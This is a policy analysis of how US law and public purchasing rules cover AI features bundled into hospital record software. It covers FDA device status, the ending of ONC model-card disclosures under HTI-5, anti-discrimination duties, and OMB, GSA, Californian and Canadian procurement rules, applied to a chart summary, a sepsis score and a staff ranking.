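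Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a vendor can be held responsible for high-risk uses it failed to exclude, but an American vendor is usually in a stronger position if it makes no medical claim. It could lose that position by running an advertisement aimed at clinics or giving a demonstration in which the assistant suggests diagnoses.

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The FDA says on its web page for the paper that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The FDA leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. It suggests grading risk by what a function does, from giving information to acting by itself, and by what could happen if someone relied on a wrong output.

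Covington notes that this does not settle which generative functions are devices. The FDA acknowledges that "some or all" of the uses now appearing in health care may fall outside its focus. For products that are devices, the agency says the manufacturer has to evaluate the finished device, even if another company built the underlying model. It asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to changes in that model, and suggests that model developers could voluntarily file information with the FDA that manufacturers could reference. If a medical summary feature is a device, its vendor would therefore remain responsible for it even if the model developer told the vendor very little.

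The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for better monitoring afterwards. This could bring useful tools to patients sooner. But finding errors would depend more on hospitals, which currently have no duty to look for them and must report only deaths and serious injuries.

These questions are likely to remain open for some time. MedTech Dive reported after the paper's release that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports in its article *GenAI* that the FDA has received more than 500 comments. Draft guidance on generative AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027, but Covington warned in August that formal policy could be months or years away.

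### Classifying the three features

The sepsis score (B) is almost certainly a device. The FDA gives the example of software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts a professional. In the FDA's view, such software gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision, so it fails two of the conditions for the exemption. If the score also uses hourly vital signs, the FDA would probably treat them as a pattern, and the score would then fail the other two conditions.

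The new enforcement discretion doesn't help the vendor, because it covers only functions that meet every other condition. The vendor could object that guidance is not binding and that the statute never mentions time-critical decisions. A court might be more receptive to this argument than the FDA, but few vendors would want to base a product on it. If the vendor supplied the score without the necessary FDA authorisation, it broke the law on the night of the update.

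The staff ranking (C) is not a device, because nobody intends it to diagnose or treat anyone. It helps run the hospital, and Congress excluded such administrative support from the definition of a device. A bad ranking could leave a ward without the right skills on a night shift, but that risk would not bring the feature under FDA review. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, it was the easiest of the three features to classify as high-risk.

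The chart summary (A) is probably not a device, but this is uncertain. The FDA includes patient data reports and summaries among the functions that can be exempt. Its examples are modest, such as software that helps a professional assemble discharge papers. In a closer example, software drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings with a specific diagnostic recommendation. The FDA would use enforcement discretion there because a professional reviews, revises and finalises the draft. The hospital's summary differs because nobody finalises it before a doctor reads it.

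A language model does more than display the record when it leaves information out of a summary. The vendor could still argue that the summary only displays the record and contains no recommendation, but that argument is more plausible for a list of recent test results. If the summary does support treatment decisions, doctors must be able to check its basis. Links from each sentence to the original note would help them verify what the summary contains, but would not reveal a missing allergy. The FDA expects recommendations to rest on inputs that do not omit important information, but it has not said how a vendor should show this for a summary whose main weakness is omission.

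The summary would almost certainly be a device if it began to interpret heart traces or to name a likely diagnosis for a patient in an emergency. The vendor could add either ability in another overnight update, so the hospital should ask it to state in writing which clinical features it considers devices, which FDA decision covers each of those, and which exemption it relies on for each of the others.

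## AI in patient-record software: disclosure rules and who evaluates

American hospitals get much of their predictive AI from the company that supplies their patient-record software. The main figures come from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office for health software, which was also called ASTP for a time. ASTP (2025) found that 71% of hospitals used predictive models built into or launched from their records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Of the hospitals using such models, 80% had models from their record vendor, 52% had models from other companies, and 50% had models they had built themselves.

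Among customers of the leading record vendor, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals with other vendors. This may be partly because larger and richer hospitals tend to choose the leading product. But such a gap would also be likely if many hospitals adopt whatever AI their record vendor includes.

The FDA never reviews many of these models, because they are exempt from device law or the agency has chosen not to enforce it against them. Since January 2025, a separate federal rule has partly filled this gap by making record vendors disclose how their models work. That requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

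### What record vendors have had to disclose

ONC certifies record software that meets its standards. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) describes the certification programme as voluntary. However, hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on health-care AI, so a vendor would struggle to sell them uncertified record software. ONC used this leverage in a rule known as HTI-1, which added AI disclosure requirements at 45 CFR 170.315(b)(11).

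The requirements cover models that learn relationships from training data and use them to support decisions, for example by making predictions or recommendations. HIMSS (2024), a professional body for health technology, lists large language models as covered, along with models that predict opioid overdoses or hospital bed capacity. The rule does not cover simulations that run on values people choose, or techniques that find groupings in data without predicting anything unknown.

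A vendor has to make disclosures only for models it "supplies" as part of a certified product. ONC (2024) defines these as models that the vendor has "authored, developed, or explicitly offered" to its customers. ONC explains that these can include models built by another company. The vendor has no such duty for a model that the hospital finds and connects by itself.

This definition suits bundled features because it doesn't depend on a separate price or purchase, so a free overnight update can count. It also gives the hospital one company to question, even when the vendor has to get the answers from a model developer.

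For each predictive model, the vendor must provide 31 items of information, called source attributes. People often call this information a model card and compare it to a food label. The table groups the main items and applies them to the sepsis score (B).

| What the vendor discloses | What the hospital could learn about the sepsis score | May the vendor say the information is unavailable? |
|---|---|---|
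| Developer and source of funding | Who built the model and who paid for it | No |
| Purpose, intended patients and users | Whether the vendor designed it for children as well as adults | No |
| Known risks and unsuitable uses | Where the vendor expects it to fail | No |
| Training data and inputs | Whether age or sex affects the score, and whose records trained it | No |
| Tests on data from elsewhere | Whether it worked outside the hospitals that supplied its training data | Yes |
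| Tests on local data | Whether it works on this hospital's patients | Yes |
| Schedule for updates and repeat tests | How often the vendor corrects it | Yes |

The last column comes from the regulation, which ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) reproduces. For some attributes, including the results a hospital would most want to see, the software need only indicate that no information is available. A vendor that has never tested its score outside the hospitals where it trained the model can comply by saying so. That disclosure is still useful, because a hospital that reads it knows the score needs testing before nurses rely on it.

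HTI-1 requires vendors to describe their models and manage the risks, but it sets no minimum accuracy, so a vendor can publish a complete card for a poor model. Because the vendor writes the card, a hospital can use it as a starting point for an evaluation but not as a substitute for one.

### Why ONC is ending the requirement

ONC proposed removing the model cards in a rule called HTI-5, which the Federal Register (2025) published on 29 December 2025. The proposal would also have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, according to ONC's fact sheet *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The final rule removed only 14 and revised seven, Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC still went ahead with ending the model cards.

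The final rule appeared on 28 October 2026. Most of it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from Congress's audit office. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) explains that vendors will no longer have to display source attributes, keep them up to date or meet the certification rules on managing AI risks.

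ONC's first argument, in a proposal quoted by Healthcare Dive, was that it had "no publicly available evidence" that the transparency rules had improved patient care, for example by prompting hospitals to test an algorithm on local data. Asking for evidence is fair, and supporters of model cards would have a stronger case if they could name hospitals that rejected a bad model after reading one. But vendors had been under the requirement for less than a year when ONC made this argument. The federal figures on hospitals' use of AI stop in 2024, before the requirement began, so they could not have shown any effect.

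Nonalgorithmic reports three further reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and a federal anti-discrimination rule. The first is probably true, but HTI-1 requires vendors to give access only to "a limited set of identified users", so ONC had not designed the cards mainly for use during care. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of commenters opposed the removal, and some pointed out that the cards' real readers were hospitals' governance, procurement and safety teams. In a letter, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) defended the cards as a kind of nutrition label that could reveal possible bias.

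ONC expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion, which Pennic gives as about $108 million a year. The savings estimate covers every change in the rule, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but its short statement doesn't mention model cards.

Leaving safety to the FDA works only for functions that the FDA reviews. A vendor that relies on the decision-support exemption to avoid review must still let professionals check the basis of a recommendation. A vendor can avoid that requirement too by saying that its feature makes no recommendation.

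### The hospital's duty not to discriminate

The anti-discrimination rule that ONC pointed to, 45 CFR 92.210, applies to health programmes that receive federal money, including almost every American hospital. It makes the hospital responsible instead of the vendor. A hospital must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of "patient care decision support tools". It also has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of those traits as inputs, and it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

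The rule covers flowcharts, formulas and calculators as well as AI, according to Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, a law-firm summary. DLA Piper (2024) reports that the health department's civil rights office interprets the rule as covering risk prediction, diagnosis, treatment planning and the allocation of resources to patients. The rule does not cover the staff ranking (C) because that ranking evaluates employees.

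The rule still appears to be in force. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, was unchanged in February 2026. The government's online edition, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities*, still contained the surrounding part of the code in July. ONC also relied on the rule when it finalised HTI-5 in October.

But HTI-5 removes the information hospitals were supposed to use to comply. DLA Piper explains that the civil rights office expected a hospital to learn from the vendor's HTI-1 disclosures whether a tool relied on race, sex, age or the other traits. After 28 December the certification rule will no longer require the vendor to tell the hospital, which will still have a duty to find out. A large hospital group can insist on an answer, but a small hospital may get none, and it is unclear how much further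 effort a regulator would then consider "reasonable".

The hospital's specific duty to identify tools also does not cover a model that works badly for one group without using that group's defining trait as an input. Finger-clip oxygen sensors, for example, can read too high in patients with darker skin, so a sepsis score that uses those readings could underestimate these patients' risk even if race is not an input. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to that score. A score that is equally inaccurate for everyone does not breach the rule.

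### Which hospitals test their models

No federal rule requires hospitals to validate AI locally, so surveys are the best guide to whether they do. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Nong and colleagues analysed the American Hospital Association's 2023 technology survey. About 65% of hospitals used AI or predictive models connected to their records. Of these, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy using their own data, MedTech Dive reported. Only 44% had done so for bias.

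Hospitals were more likely to test if they belonged to a larger system, had high operating margins or had built models of their own rather than depending entirely on models from others.

These results probably make testing look more common than it is for bundled features. The hospitals reported on themselves and could answer "yes" without having tested every model they used. A hospital might have carefully tested its own readmission model but never checked the score its vendor switched on. Respondents also could not report on features they had not noticed. ASTP, which used the same survey for its 2023 and 2024 figures, excluded missing and "do not know" answers. Its 2024 figures come from 2,080 nonfederal hospitals that gave usable answers.

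More hospitals may be testing now. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) says that most hospitals already evaluate their AI tools but that the depth of evaluation varies. It warns that the technology gap can become a gap in care at rural and independent hospitals. Independent hospitals have had less AI to test so far. ASTP found that 37% of them used predictive AI in 2024, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems. If vendors switch on more features by default, use at independent hospitals could rise quickly without a matching rise in testing.

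National figures for generative tools, such as those that draft notes or summarise charts, are older than the products now on sale. *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a survey of 2,174 hospitals conducted from April to September 2024. It found that 31.5% used generative AI within their record software and another 24.7% planned to within a year. The headline adds the two figures, so it is a forecast that relies on hospitals' plans. The figures measure adoption and do not show whether hospitals have checked what their summary tools leave out.

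### Testing once for many hospitals

It would be wasteful for thousands of hospitals to repeat the same tests on the same vendor's model, and many could not run them well. Several kinds of organisation could share the work, but each has a problem with money or independence.

A network of hospitals can test a model once and give its members the results. The members pay, so the testers don't depend on the vendor, but an independent hospital needs some way to join. The results transfer best between hospitals with similar patients and working habits.

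Accreditors already inspect hospitals, which pay for the service. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest American hospital accreditor, published voluntary guidance on responsible AI use jointly with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies. The guidance covers monitoring and checks for bias. An accreditor can establish whether a hospital has a process for testing its AI, but doing so does not test the model itself.

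In 2024, Shah and colleagues proposed a national network of independent assurance laboratories to test AI models in the medical journal *JAMA*. It is hard to settle who would pay for them. A laboratory that depends on vendors' fees has a reason to keep vendors happy, while one that charges hospitals may be too expensive for those that need it most. Public funding would avoid both problems, but HTI-5 suggests that the federal government currently wants to do less in this area.

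Record vendors can also help hospitals test for themselves. In 2024 Epic, the largest American record vendor, released free software for checking models on a hospital's own data. The software considerably lowers the cost of testing, but the hospital still needs someone who can run it and interpret the results. The hospital should also choose its own standard for success, since a vendor has an interest in measures that make its model look good.

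A government agency that buys or uses AI on a large scale has more power to demand records than any single hospital. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in six states in which AI from six companies helps decide in advance whether to approve treatments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. In the first three months, Medicare had sent unannounced compliance demands to four of the six companies. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human review. The increase is not an error rate, because a system may properly send doubtful cases to a person. But the records allow outsiders to ask why reviewers changed so many results, and no such records exist for most bundled features.

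Shared testing is most useful for finding models that work badly everywhere. It cannot show whether a particular ward takes temperatures often enough for the sepsis score to work, so each hospital would still need a smaller check of its own.

### The chart summary and the sepsis score

Suppose the hospital's record software is certified under HTI-1. The sepsis score is a predictive model that the vendor built and supplies, so the vendor must provide a model card for it until 28 December. The hospital can use the card to check which patients' records the model was trained on and whether anyone has tested it elsewhere. After that date, the hospital will depend on the FDA's public summary, if the vendor obtained clearance, and on whatever the vendor agrees to disclose. The score probably uses age. If it does, the anti-discrimination rule requires the hospital to make reasonable efforts to identify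 and reduce any risk of discrimination. The hospital should at least compare how often the score misses sepsis in older and younger patients, but it doesn't have to remove age, which may be a good predictor.

HTI-5 removes more disclosure for the chart summary (A). According to a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, HTI-1 probably covers generative AI if the record vendor supplies it and clinicians use it to support decisions. On that reading, the vendor must give the hospital a model card for the summary even though another company built the language model. The vendor could again argue that the summary only displays the record, but doctors clearly use it when they prescribe. Once the requirement ends, no federal rule on record software will entitle the hospital to information about the summary, and the FDA probably won't review it either.

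The anti-discrimination rule is also harder to apply to the summary. The language model reads notes that mention patients' age, sex and sometimes race, but it is unclear whether free text counts as an input that "measures" those traits. A cautious hospital would assume it does and check whether the summary leaves out more for some groups of patients than for others.

The hospital should save copies of both cards before 28 December, since the vendor may remove them from the software afterwards. It should also record the version each card describes, because a card for one version may be inaccurate for the next.

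## Public purchasing rules and the features that bypass them

The hospital in the example is a public body, so it must also follow rules on how it spends money. These rules could fill some of the gaps in product law, because a public buyer can demand test results that no regulator requires and refuse to buy without them. But it can do this only when it buys something, and the hospital bought its software three years before the AI features arrived.

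### Where AI review enters a normal purchase

Johnson and colleagues give the most detailed account of how American cities buy AI. Between December 2023 and June 2024 they interviewed 19 employees of seven cities, most of them in technology departments, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They checked the answers against the cities' purchasing handbooks, contract templates and AI policies where they could get them. All seven cities used AI from vendors, and five had no capacity to build their own.

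In a full purchase, the city publishes a request for proposals and vendors send detailed bids. In one purchase, a panel of ten employees scored each bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan, then met to pick three vendors for live demonstrations. The city negotiates a contract with the winner, and in some places the city council has to approve it. Employees then oversee the contract.

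A city can add an AI review at several of these points. Some cities put questions about training data and testing into their requests for proposals or added AI terms to their contracts. Three had set up a separate AI review, in which IT staff assess a tool before anyone acquires it. Many cities relied only on the usual IT review, which covers matters such as security, ease of use and compatibility. That review is based on the assumption that software does what its programmers intended, so it doesn't cover whether a model is accurate for the city's residents.

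Even a full purchasing process may not include a test. When a vendor kept a system behind a paywall, cities had to sign a contract before they could use it. After harms came to light, three employees regretted the terms they had negotiated. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract allowed only five support calls.

The table shows which steps remain when AI arrives in other ways.

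| Step | What an AI review can add | Free tool, or price below the threshold | Another government's contract | Feature added to a running contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the need | What happens if the AI is wrong | Often one employee's choice | The department does this | No one does this |
| Publish requirements | Questions about data and testing | No such step | The other government did this | Came before the feature existed |
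| Compare bids | Scores for the answers, a demonstration | No such step | The other government did this | Came before the feature existed |
| IT review | The risks of this particular use | Depends on the city | Depends on the city | Only if someone notices the feature |
| Negotiate the contract | Terms on testing and updates | Vendor's standard terms | Often the other government's terms | Came before the feature existed |
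| Oversee the contract | Checks on results | Often nobody's job | Possible | Possible |

### What the cities could not see or refuse

In many cities, employees could use a government purchasing card to buy software below a set price at their own discretion. One IT director told Johnson and colleagues that his department had trouble learning about these purchases before they happened. He recalled an employee using a free transcription tool that risked passing residents' information to its vendor, which could use the information to improve its models.

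An inexpensive purchase can still affect many people. *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) describes a parking study that a city launched in a neighbourhood with a history of heavy policing. The vendor recorded parking with cameras and used AI to analyse the recordings. Because the study covered only one square, it cost too little to go through the full purchasing process. Pilots are small by design, so many will fall below the price threshold for that process, including pilots of tools that a city later uses everywhere.

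Public bodies can also adopt a contract that another government has already negotiated. Officials call this "piggybacking". It often makes sense for a small city, since a larger one probably had more bargaining power and better lawyers. But the small city often gets no chance to add its own AI terms, and the larger city had no reason to check whether the tool would work for residents elsewhere.

Customers have the least power over a feature when the vendor adds it during an existing contract. At least two of the 19 participants said vendors had refused to let their cities opt out of new AI features. At least six had struggled to disable AI that was deeply embedded in software their cities needed. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI note-taker. A hospital doesn't have that option with its patient records software, which is much harder to replace than a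 meeting tool.

Officials' authority also affected whether purchases went ahead. When a vendor told one director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, she turned down the purchase because her city had made AI review a condition of approval. Vendors gave similar answers elsewhere, but reviewers there had no power to stop the purchases, and many went ahead.

The participants disagreed about who should evaluate an AI system once it is running. Four had tested systems themselves, while seven thought the vendor should do it. One city that used AI to detect gunshots got neither test results nor advice on testing from its vendor, so its staff had to invent their own measures. Johnson and colleagues side with the four, because a city knows its residents' needs and a vendor has a reason not to report bad results. That is a good argument for giving the city the final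 judgement, but a weaker one for giving it all the work, since many cities have nobody who can interpret an error rate. One privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for performance figures without knowing what counted as good.

The sample was small and not random. The researchers started with professional contacts in four cities, who introduced them to people in three more. They interviewed no vendors or residents. Ten of the 19 participants worked in cities of over 500,000 people. Small cities, which are much more common, probably have a harder time because they have fewer specialists to notice a new feature. The researchers conclude that cities acquire most AI outside the formal process, but they did not count acquisitions. Their interviews are good evidence that these routes exist and cause trouble, but much weaker evidence of how often cities use them.

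Zick and colleagues found a case that closely resembles the hospital's. They spoke to officials in Canada, Brazil and Singapore about the checklists that governments use when buying AI. One official described a case-management system meant to help welfare caseworkers evaluate claims. The software used AI to decide the order in which caseworkers saw claims, which could affect the outcomes. Nobody had thought about AI when the purchase began, so the rules on buying AI never applied. The purchasing process was linear, and no later step sent the buyer back to the questions about AI.

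This is one official's account, with no named agency and no measurement of the effect on claimants. But it is consistent with Kim and Kesari's finding that American states now acquire AI through contract renewals. At renewal, the state can ask about features added since the last one, but a feature could be in use for most of a seven-year contract before anyone asks.

### The US federal rules and the word processor

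Federal agencies have more specific rules, in memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, covers buying AI. It applies to tenders issued from 30 September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency uses an option to renew or extend them after that date.

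An agency must bring together staff from different fields, identify the uses it can reasonably foresee, and test proposed systems as far as practicable. Its contract must let it keep evaluating the AI afterwards. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined itself, which the vendor should not be able to see and which resemble the data in actual use as closely as possible. This comes close to requiring local validation, which the EU AI Act does not expressly require of anyone.

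M-25-22 leaves out much bundled AI. It uses the definition of an AI system in the Advancing American AI Act, which includes AI that is part of another system but excludes "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded". The Act's examples are a word processor and a map navigation system.

OMB tells agencies to apply this exclusion by asking whether the product is widely available to the public for commercial use, and not specialised or customised for the agency, and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. Ordinary word-processing software that uses AI to suggest text or correct grammar would probably qualify, but software that people use mainly for its AI would not.

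Both questions apply to the product as a whole, regardless of what the AI inside it does. Suppose a vendor adds a function to its word processor that compares job applicants. The word processor is still widely available and used mainly for writing, so on a literal reading the exclusion still applies. If the vendor sold the same function separately, AI would be its main purpose and M-25-22 would cover it. Bundling can therefore exempt a function from the purchasing rules even though its effect on applicants is the same.

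An agency could reject this reading because OMB's example mentions only text suggestions and corrections, and a function that ranks people may be too different to qualify. But the statute has no exception for risky features, and an agency short on time has little reason to look for one.

M-25-22 gives agencies only advice about features added during a contract. It says they "should consider, where relevant" requiring vendors to notify them before adding new AI enhancements, features or components. The passage presents this as a requirement of section 3(g), but that section is about a shared collection of purchasing advice. A later OMB memorandum instead cites section 3(h), which tells agencies to decide whether vendors should disclose AI that they were not asked to use. Whichever section is meant, an agency can consider a notice requirement and decide against it.

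### Rules that follow the use

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) covers how agencies use AI. It applies to both new and existing AI, and covers only the functions that rely on AI, not the whole system around them. A free update that adds an AI feature can therefore give an agency duties under M-25-21 even if the agency buys nothing.

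The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, among other things, people's rights or safety. OMB lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment. The list also covers decisions about federal employees' promotion, performance and reassignment to new tasks.

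Before using high-impact AI, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world results and complete an impact assessment. Someone who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Once the AI is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, give affected people a way to appeal. The agency must still test the AI if the vendor keeps the model secret. If it can't examine the model, it can send test questions to the service and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back.

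Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI function. Of the regimes compared so far, this is the only one that clearly requires the using organisation to test AI before relying on it. It binds only federal agencies, and because it is an instruction within the executive branch, it gives an injured patient little basis for a lawsuit.

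M-25-21 repeats the statute's exclusion of common commercial products in its definition of an "AI system", but not in its separate definition of "AI", the term to which it attaches the high-impact duties. An agency that used an AI feature in its word processor to rank job applicants could therefore be exempt from the buying rules but still have to test the feature under the rules on use. OMB has not said so explicitly, and an agency could argue that the exclusion was meant to apply to both sets of rules. The literal reading fits the purpose of M-25-21 better, since a bad ranking has the same effect on an applicant whichever product it came from.

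Agencies can avoid the high-impact duties in several ways. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example if it would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short, the chief AI officer has certified them, and people can opt in or out where possible. A free trial that a vendor starts without telling anyone would not qualify as an exempt pilot.

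An agency can more easily avoid the high-impact label by saying that its staff merely take the AI's output into account, so the output is not a "principal basis" for the decision. OMB writes that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but also that AI may play some part in a sensitive decision without being a principal basis for it. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that the government's personnel office concluded in August 2026 that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants was probably not high-impact. By contrast, the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act treat a tool as potentially high-risk even if it only advises.

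The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found that agencies and vendors also have difficulty working out when in a purchase to assess risks, because AI guidance was added to older purchasing rules. A bundled feature may not go through any purchasing stage at which its risks could be assessed.

Both memoranda still appear to be in force in December 2026. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) adds to them and implements President Trump's order against what he calls "woke AI". An agency that buys software containing a large language model must now request information about that model. For language models in general, agencies must request at least the rules on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training or testing, guidance for users and a way to send feedback. The requirement does not apply to models that agencies acquire under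 a free open-source licence, although OMB still expects agencies to check those models before use.

This closes part of the gap, since an agency buying a word processor must at least ask about the language model in it. But OMB wants the information in order to judge whether a model is truthful and politically neutral. A model could satisfy both principles and still leave an allergy out of a summary of a patient's chart. The memorandum also expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

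### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that federal agencies can use. In 2026 it drafted a standard AI clause for them. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the first draft, used the statute's definition of an AI system. The June draft covered only large language models that process government data. It also exempted models embedded in common commercial products and models incidental to the main purpose of a purchase, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*.

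GSA issued the current version at the end of September as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual regulations that contracting officers can apply without waiting for formal rulemaking. They could use it immediately, have had to include it in new contracts since 19 October, and may add it to existing ones. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation.

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause now expressly covers document and productivity tools that use AI. This at least narrows the June exceptions, since a word processor is the standard example of a common commercial product. The new scope is also better, because an assistant in a word processor can read the same confidential documents as one the agency bought separately.

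The clause requires vendors to notify the government within seven days of a material change that makes outputs more biased, weakens safety measures or reduces performance or truthfulness. This helps if a vendor knowingly replaces a model with a worse one, but a vendor that adds a new function and thinks it works well has no such change to report. The clause also allows the government to run its own tests for bias, truthfulness and safety, and to suspend the use of a model at any time, but does not require any agency to do either.

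In August PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called for a clearer scope, a phased introduction and lighter compliance burdens. GSA made several changes that companies wanted, including dropping most of the language on "unbiased AI principles". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, greeted that change with "Hallelujah" because she considered the original requirement unworkable both technically and in a contract (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The clause is mainly about protecting data, so a company that follows it perfectly may still supply a model that nobody has tested for the agency's purpose.

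### What a one-dollar price sets off

In August and September 2025, GSA announced nearly free AI offers to federal agencies under its OneGov programme. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. Agencies that already had Microsoft's most expensive government office subscription could get Copilot at no extra cost for up to 12 months, which made Copilot a bundled feature in the strict sense. Anthropic also had a $1 offer, which it extended to 31 October 2026 (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*).

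Federal employees can generally buy something for under $15,000 without seeking competing quotes, so a $1 price by itself triggers hardly any purchasing review. But neither OMB memorandum on AI has a minimum price. An agency that pays $1 for a chatbot still has to follow M-25-22 if it is buying an AI system, and must test any high-impact use under M-25-21. It also needs a security authorisation before it runs the system.

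Whether anyone carries out these duties depends on who notices the offer. GSA can negotiate prices and security terms for all agencies, which saves them much repeated work. But it can't test how each agency will use the tool, and the same one-dollar deal may cover a chatbot that drafts press releases and one that summarises disability claims.

Low prices also don't last. Shortly before its offer expired, Anthropic agreed to a 40% discount on usage with no minimum purchase, according to Wilkinson (2026) in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. With this kind of pricing, an agency's bill can start near zero and rise as staff use the tool more, so there may never be a single purchase large enough to make a manager check whether the tool works.

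Since March 2026, OMB has also collected reports on the technology agreements that agencies approve, under its *Reinforcing Transparency Accountability and Oversight of Federal Technology* (2026). These reports could make one-dollar deals easier to find, provided an official approves them as agreements. When an update adds AI to an existing product, there is no new agreement for an official to approve.

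### California and Canada

California's March 2024 guidelines for state agencies distinguish intentional purchases, in which an agency sets out to buy generative AI, from incidental ones, in which generative AI comes as part of something else. For an intentional purchase, the agency must identify the need, assess the risks and test the model adequately. Incidental purchases carry lighter duties, such as making an executive responsible for monitoring the AI and training staff to use it acceptably.

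This is better than excluding embedded AI altogether, because someone has to be responsible for it. But the distinction between intentional and incidental purchases depends on what the buyer had in mind, which is a poor guide to risk. Buying a tool for polishing emails is intentional, while getting a tool for summarising medical files along with record software is incidental. The guidelines also cover only generative AI, so they would not cover a predictive sepsis score or staff ranking. A feature added in a free update three years later is not a purchase at all, even an incidental one.

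Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a federal department to complete an impact assessment before it uses an automated system to make or support administrative decisions about people. This requirement applies regardless of how the department got the system or what it paid. The assessment assigns the system to one of four levels according to its likely effects, and higher levels bring stricter requirements. The department must update the assessment if the system's functions or scope change.

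In principle, this would have caught the welfare system that ranked claims, but someone must first realise that the software has started to influence decisions. Zick and colleagues also found that the directive calls for bias testing and continued monitoring without prescribing how to do either. A vendor can show that its model is equally accurate for two groups even though its errors harm only one of them, and an official without technical training might accept equal accuracy as proof of fairness.

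### Should every feature have a review?

One objection to reviewing bundled AI is that there is too much of it. If every spelling suggestion needed an impact assessment, agencies would stop buying software or, more likely, fill in the forms without thinking. The exclusion for word processors therefore exists for a good reason. Experts are also scarce. The specialist offices that Zick and colleagues spoke to could advise other departments partly because their governments bought only a few AI systems a year. They could not have kept up with requests if every software update had produced another one.

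The usual reply is that review should depend on how a feature is used, not on its price. As far as risk is concerned, this is right. Reviewers could skip the spelling suggestions and examine the ranking of claims, even if both arrived in the same free update.

But price has a practical advantage. A purchase produces an invoice and a request for approval, so somebody has to notice it, whereas a change in use produces neither. One official told Zick and colleagues that departments most often asked whether their system was risky enough to need a review. A rule that applies only to risky uses therefore needs a quick way to identify them and a person assigned to do it.

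Zick and colleagues recommend putting all AI through some checklist, even if only to confirm that the risk is low. For most bundled features, the checklist could ask only whether the feature scores, ranks or advises on people, and whether an error could seriously harm anyone. If both answers are no, the feature needs no further review unless its use changes. A department that wants to keep a feature has a reason to understate its risk, so someone outside the department should check a sample of the answers.

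Short reviews still take time and effort, and they will sometimes miss a risk that only a full assessment would have found. Those drawbacks are reasonable to accept to avoid assessing every feature in full. The present thresholds are worse, since they can require months of review for expensive software that has little effect on anyone, yet let a free score be used for every patient on a ward without review.

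### The hospital under these rules

If the hospital belongs to an American county, the OMB memoranda do not bind it, so its purchasing depends on county and state rules. Unless the county has an AI review that covers free features, the purchasing process will not require anyone to look at the sepsis score (B) until the contract comes up for renewal.

The federal rules would apply if the hospital belonged to the Department of Veterans Affairs, which serves former members of the armed forces. Patient-record software would probably not count as a common commercial product, because it is specialised and the general public can't readily buy it. The table shows how each rule would apply to the three features.

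| Federal rule | Chart summary (A) | Sepsis score (B) | Staff ranking (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, on using AI | High-impact if it becomes a principal basis for treatment | Presumed high-impact, so the hospital must test it before use | Presumed high-impact if it is a principal basis for promotion |
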